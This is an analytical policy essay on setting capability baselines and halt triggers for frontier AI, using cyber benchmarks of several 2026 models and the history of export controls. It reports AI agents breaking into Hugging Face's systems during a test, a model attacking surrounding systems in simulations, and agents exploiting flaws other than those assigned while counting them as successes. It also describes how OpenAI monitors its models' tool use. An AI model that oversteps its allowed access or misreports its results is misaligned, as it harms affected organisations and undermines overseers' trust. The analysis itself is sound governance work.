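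Some of the increases were still justified. By 1999 the old limit of 2,000 already applied to a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4. Keeping it would have required licences for ordinary office equipment and prevented very little. The point about connected computers was also sound for many tasks, because a buyer who could not get one large machine could link many small ones that needed no licence. The government made a much weaker case that each new limit was the right one, because it concentrated on what buyers could get and neglected what they could do with it.

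A cap of ten times the first limit would have held the limit at 20,000 and prevented the August 2000 increase. But it would probably have become unworkable within a few years, as ordinary servers passed that rating. A cap works better on a measure of harmful ability than on a measure of general computing power, which nearly all buyers use for harmless work.

The comparison with a halt trigger fails in two other ways. An exporter whose product exceeded the limit had to apply for a licence but could often still make the sale, so a limit that was too low mostly caused delays and some lost business. A baseline that is too low can halt the development of frontier models, so there is a stronger reason to correct it. But the United States could not stop foreign companies from building faster processors, whereas a halt agreement may cover most of the developers whose models would otherwise raise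 the baseline. Its parties therefore have much more control over what becomes "available anyway".

### Who holds the toolkit and who decides

When a baseline is set by international agreement, the members must also decide who may approve a revision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a few dozen countries coordinate export controls, decides by consensus. It revised its common control list in December 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the United States implemented the revision a year later, raising the control level for computers from 28,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). But the United States had already allowed exports of computers up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as China since January 2002, through an exception to its licensing rules. The consensus requirement prevented any member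 from changing the common list alone, but it did not prevent a member from loosening its own controls first.

A halt agreement should therefore forbid national exceptions that raise the baseline, but let any country use a lower one. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar division within the United States, in which federal law sets minimum requirements and states can be stricter.

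No single organisation should store the toolkit, run the tests and decide on revisions. At present, developers largely do all three for their own thresholds, as OpenAI still did in November 2026. Even a conscientious internal committee would not satisfy a rival company or a foreign government.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes testing, audits and outside evaluators with access like an employee's. According to InfoCom, government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. Gupta adds in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that audits could block the deployment of unsafe systems. Developers would no longer control the testing, but countries would still have to settle whose agency to believe, since Amodei's outline is for national law.

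Several custodians can hold identical copies of the toolkit. When they store it, they publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Any party can then check its copy, run it and compare scores with the others. This gives the toolkit a practical advantage over perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposes for its limits. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check.

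The test targets need more secrecy, because a party that has them could train its models on them. Each party could contribute a share of the targets, and testers could evaluate models from that party's developers only on the other parties' targets. Someone neutral would still have to check that the shares are comparable, because a party might supply targets that happen to suit its own tools or that a rival's model handles badly.

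Raising or lowering the baseline should require consensus or a large majority, and the old baseline should stay in force if the parties can't agree. If lowering it were easier, countries that are behind could vote to halt the leader. A confirmed test result should be enough to fire the trigger, because if that also needed consensus, the party whose model had exceeded the margin could block the halt.

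States that keep their own attack tools secret create another difficulty. Suppose an intelligence agency can already solve 50 of the 100 programs, the public toolkit solves 20, and the toolkit and a new model together solve 60. That is 40 more than the public baseline but only 10 more than the agency can solve. The state may conclude that a halt is pointless, or ask for a higher baseline without showing why.

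The parties can deal with this by counting a tool only if all of them can run it. The baseline then stays at 20, which is the right comparison for criminals and smaller states that don't have the agency's tools. Under this rule, the parties also gain nothing by exaggerating secret abilities.

To convince others that its secret tools work as claimed, a state could attack the test targets from its own facility and hand over only the working exploits. The other parties could confirm that the exploits work, but not that the state had found them without a covered model. Each exploit would also reveal something about the state's methods. The demonstration could help the parties estimate what a halt would achieve, but it shouldn't raise the baseline. If the tools later leak, the parties can add them to the baseline through a recorded decision. They would need evidence that attackers now have the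 tools, but the state wouldn't have to admit that it wrote them.

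## What each reference point would have said about the models of 2026

Four models from 2026 show how much the choice of reference point matters: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (February), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (August and September) and GPT-6 Cyber (November). For this comparison, the fixed conventional baseline dates from the end of 2022, the fixed baseline with AI dates from the end of 2025, and the absolute threshold is OpenAI's definition of Critical. The trigger counts working exploits or completed attacks, the margin is 25 percentage points, and the operator is moderately skilled.

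Nobody appears to have run a stored set of conventional tools on the tests these models took. Any comparison of the models with the conventional baseline therefore depends on an estimate of how well those tools would have done.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes the company's earlier preparations for such a model and reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November.

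On this test, a rolling trigger would have fired in November 2025, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 49 points above the baseline. A rolling baseline can therefore catch a sudden jump, but it misses a series of smaller steps. By February 2026, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was part of the baseline, so a perfect score would have been only 24 points higher. The same is true of the fixed baseline with AI.

The conventional baseline is harder to apply. A moderately skilled person with ordinary tools can solve some of these puzzles, and nobody can calculate a model's lead without knowing how many that person can solve.

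### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and had given around 40 organisations access by early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

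Flaws this old had survived years of heavy testing with conventional tools. That is evidence of a gain over them, although it doesn't show what conventional tools would have found with the same money and attention.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most careful review of the public evidence. It treats exploitation and discovery separately. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

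Anthropic's published ExploitBench results support this. Every model it tested could trigger known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and later models made any progress towards an exploit inside V8's sandbox. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the benchmark's creators verified the results and transcripts.

The main independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Mythos was almost certainly the model that completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 later. Epoch explains that testers used two versions of Mythos, an early one and a stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners, so the improvement may reflect a change of model as well as chance.

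On a second network, called Cooling Tower, the stronger version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed all ten. Its 30-point lead exceeds the 25-point margin, but the sample is very small. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded three times in total, the first model would have all three successes about one time in ten.

The evidence on discovery is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to find such flaws, and older models might have produced much of the same rise with that budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found only one vulnerability, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

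### The dispute over Mythos

Several critics argued that existing models could already do what Anthropic had presented as new. The best-known test is in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells a competing system. Fort took a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, all of which identified it. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

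Fort's test left out the search for the vulnerable code, which is much of the work. He gave the models the one function that contained the flaw, told them that its input came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. Before asking about exploitation, he told them which memory protections were missing and that the flaw let an attacker overwrite enough memory for an exploit.

The real attack had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but there was space for only about 304 bytes at a time. Mythos had solved this by splitting the instructions across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem, none of the models proposed that solution. Several suggested other solutions, which he did not test.

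A follow-up weakens the result further. After a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the corrected code, Fort gave the corrected function to six models, three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised it as safe every time. The 3.6-billion-parameter model called it vulnerable in all three runs, so its correct answer on the original code is very weak evidence that it can detect the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was also much harder for small models, and only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

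*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that spotting a flaw in a short extract, with hints, doesn't show that a model could have discovered it. Fort himself says the tests don't show that a model can find and exploit a flaw from start to finish. AISLE then built a scanner that searches a whole codebase without hand-picked extracts. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a 3.6-billion-parameter model. This answers the objection for one flaw, but the scanner's value depends on how many false alarms it raises for each real finding.

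Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a fairer test of what attackers could already use. Vidoc gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 an open-source coding agent and a standard procedure for reviewing code in chunks. The models cleanly reproduced the FreeBSD and OpenBSD findings and one in the encryption library Botan. Vidoc also tested examples from FFmpeg and wolfSSL, and called its overall result "more mixed".

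The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* points out that these replications cast doubt on whether the abilities were exclusive to Mythos, but not on its performance. They compare Mythos with other language models, mostly on discovery. This makes it less likely that Mythos would have fired a rolling trigger based on discovery, but the replications provide little evidence about exploitation and don't test conventional tools. If AISLE is right that small models can find such flaws, models probably passed the conventional baseline for discovery well before Mythos.

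### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench but warns that some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it found during the test.

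OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel to attack. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or directions. Up to 64 copies of the model worked in parallel. Astra built a working browser attack in 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

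OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found flaws and parts of exploits in browsers but no complete attack. The company added that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of combining a model with other tools. Running the model with a reference toolkit would help fill that gap.

Irregular, an outside evaluation company, worked with OpenAI to test Astra before release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It used different targets than OpenAI did and blocked internet access, so its results don't contradict OpenAI's. They also don't confirm the part of the Critical definition that concerns hardened systems.

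The system card gives enough scores to estimate Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on four tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Gain in points | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (attacks on real software and hardware) | 15% | 38% | 23 | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-step attacks) | 27% | 59% | 32 | Irregular |
| Sandbox Bench (mostly zero-days in software that runs or filters untrusted material) | 4.5% | 45.5% | 41 | OpenAI |
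| SRE-Bench (working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% | 30.5 | OpenAI |

With a margin of 25 points, a rolling trigger fires on three of these tests but not on FrontierCyber. The result also depends on which rival models count. Epoch lists a score of 36.7 percent on CyScenarioBench for Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. If attackers could use Mythos 5, Astra's lead on that test falls from 32 points to 22, which is below the margin.

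The fixed baseline with AI gives a clearer result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, scored zero on CyScenarioBench, so Astra leads it by 59 points. Another 2025 model may have done better, but it would have needed more than 34 percent to keep Astra from setting off the trigger. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent on the same test, so a 2025 score of only about 4 percent would have kept it from setting off the trigger.

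### What OpenAI paused

One of the two causes of the restrictions on Astra was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed this incident.

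The second cause was the finding on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. The company paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

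These measures set OpenAI back, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests they may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. But a halt would have stopped all development of Astra and probably of its successors. OpenAI let compliant work and smaller training runs continue, decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and restarted its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical. Its decision also did not bind competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping".

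OpenAI can reply that safeguards matter as well as capability. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. These results are evidence about whether a model will attack on its own, but weaker evidence about people misusing it. A halt trigger that measures only capability would fire regardless of such results, so a drafter who wants safeguards to count has to write them into the conditions for ending the halt.

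In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after further incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet, according to the news site The Insider. Both training pauses followed incidents, and only the narrower restriction of 7 August followed a test result.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected vetted customers and rated it Critical. The Insider reports that it scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 42.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1 percent. GPT-6 Cyber leads Astra by 6 points and GPT-5.6 Cyber by 16, so a rolling trigger doesn't fire on this test.

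A trigger set at 25 points above Astra's score, or 67.4 percent, might not have been able to fire at all. The benchmark's creators told Epoch that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws in an earlier version could lead to the required exploit. If that still holds, a model could reach 67.4 percent only if the true share is near the top of that range.

The version of the benchmark also matters. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, more than its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored in November. The newer model probably isn't worse. OpenAI now uses a version that keeps the test offline, and the number of tasks has fallen from 898 to 869, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be combined in one series.

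OpenAI says its agents found and exploited flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and most cloud servers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the mid-October run. The agents first narrowed the code to the 7 percent that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. They found 2,308 possible flaws there and reproduced 1,724 of them. They then used 948 distinct flaws to build exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The total cost was $1.2 million.

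The broadcaster CNA reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, Linux developers had already patched 61, and people had publicly reported or discussed another 299. Subtracting both groups leaves 588, which is probably how OpenAI arrived at the figure.

More than a third of the exploitable flaws were therefore already known to others, some of whom were also using AI. The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"*, for example, describes a serious kernel flaw found after a commercial AI tool searched the code for about an hour. The 360 known flaws would count for little under a rolling baseline, but they may still count under one set at the tools of 2022, because the people who found them may have needed AI to do so.

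TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5-Cyber had developed 24 such exploits. The increase from 24 to 948 measures the model's improvement only if both runs had similar budgets and instructions.

OpenAI also tested its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for attacks on a hardened Linux kernel. The system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours for about $33,000, while Google had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this kind from all participants in 2026. This comes closest to a comparison with human experts, but Google had not accepted OpenAI's 21 exploits, and the programme's participants may also have used AI.

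Outsiders have checked parts of this evidence. Mozilla classified 81 Firefox flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber as high severity, and outside kernel experts told OpenAI that ten of its exploitation techniques were new to them. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* still describes independent verification as limited. The agents' own reports also need checking. In an early run they reported 200 successes, but 20 of those used a different zero-day from the one assigned. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but a test that counts distinct flaws would give the wrong total.

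### Verdicts by model and reference point

The verdicts in this table are an interpretation of the published evidence, not official findings by any developer or tester.

| Model | Conventional tools, end of 2022 | Tools with AI, end of 2025 | Rolling baseline | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot be judged: no score for people using ordinary tools | Does not fire: at most 24 points ahead on hacking puzzles | Does not fire: same reason | Does not fire: OpenAI treated it as High |
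| Mythos Preview | Probably fires: it built difficult exploits and completed long network attacks | Probably fires: earlier models rarely built such exploits | Cannot be judged: the independent lead depends on three successes | Cannot be judged: Anthropic's claims suggest it might, but Anthropic uses no such threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fires: conventional tools would need over 34% on CyScenarioBench to prevent it | Fires: 59 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro | Cannot be judged: the lead ranges from 22 to 41 points | Fires: OpenAI's designation, with only partial outside support |
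| GPT-6 Cyber | Fires: hundreds of exploitable flaws remained after years of conventional testing | Fires: it outscores Astra | Does not fire: 6 points ahead of Astra | Fires: OpenAI's designation |

The first column is the least certain, because nobody has tested the tools it compares with the model's measured results. Running a 2022 toolkit on CyScenarioBench or FrontierCyber would replace most of the guesswork. If the trigger counted discovery instead of exploitation, the "probably fires" for Mythos against 2025 tools would become "cannot be judged", because nobody has separated the effect of the model's skill from that of the extra spending.

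GPT-6 Cyber appears to be the most capable of the four at exploitation, but it doesn't set off the rolling trigger because Astra came out two months earlier. With the 2022 baseline, the trigger is set off too easily.

### A trigger that has already fired

The main objection to a conventional baseline is that models may have passed it before any agreement existed. The evidence goes back at least to May 2025. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that OpenAI's o3 found an unknown flaw when the security researcher Sean Heelan gave it about 12,000 lines of kernel code and no tools. The model was not reliable, since only 8 of 100 runs found another flaw that Heelan already knew about.

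The AI Cyber Challenge gives a more direct comparison. Plain fuzzing found 34 of 63 flaws, and one system found 16 more, a lead of just over 25 percentage points. A trigger based on discovery would therefore have fired in August 2025 with this section's margin, and with a margin of 10 it would have fired for six of the seven systems. A trigger based on exploitation would probably have fired later, perhaps in early 2026, because earlier models made so little progress on V8. Choosing between discovery and exploitation could move the halt by half a year or more.

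The parties can keep 2022 as the reference date and raise the margin. Suppose the 2022 tools solve 5 percent of FrontierCyber. Astra solves 38 percent, a lead of 33 points. If the parties set the margin at 50 points, a model must solve 55 percent, or 125 of the 226 challenges, to fire the trigger, so Astra does not fire it.

On that test set, the trigger would fire at the same score with a baseline dated to Astra's release and a margin of 17. When testers need a new test set, though, they can rerun a stored 2022 toolkit on it but would need OpenAI's cooperation to rerun Astra.

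A higher margin works only if the test allows scores above it. Astra scores 100 percent on ExploitBench, so no margin on that test could distinguish it from a much stronger successor. Astra failed 140 FrontierCyber challenges, including seven in the hardest category, but one or two more generations of models could solve them all.

Parties will also be tempted to set the margin just above the best model on the market and raise it when the next one arrives. That would recreate a rolling baseline, even though the reference date never changed. They should therefore set the margin based on which abilities they could not tolerate, and subject it to the same revision rules and cap as the baseline.

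Some parties may conclude that Astra already has those abilities. They would see the trigger firing early as correct, even though no one had yet agreed to act on it. A halt on development would still leave Astra and GPT-6 Cyber available to their customers, so these parties would also need a separate rule to restrict models already in use.
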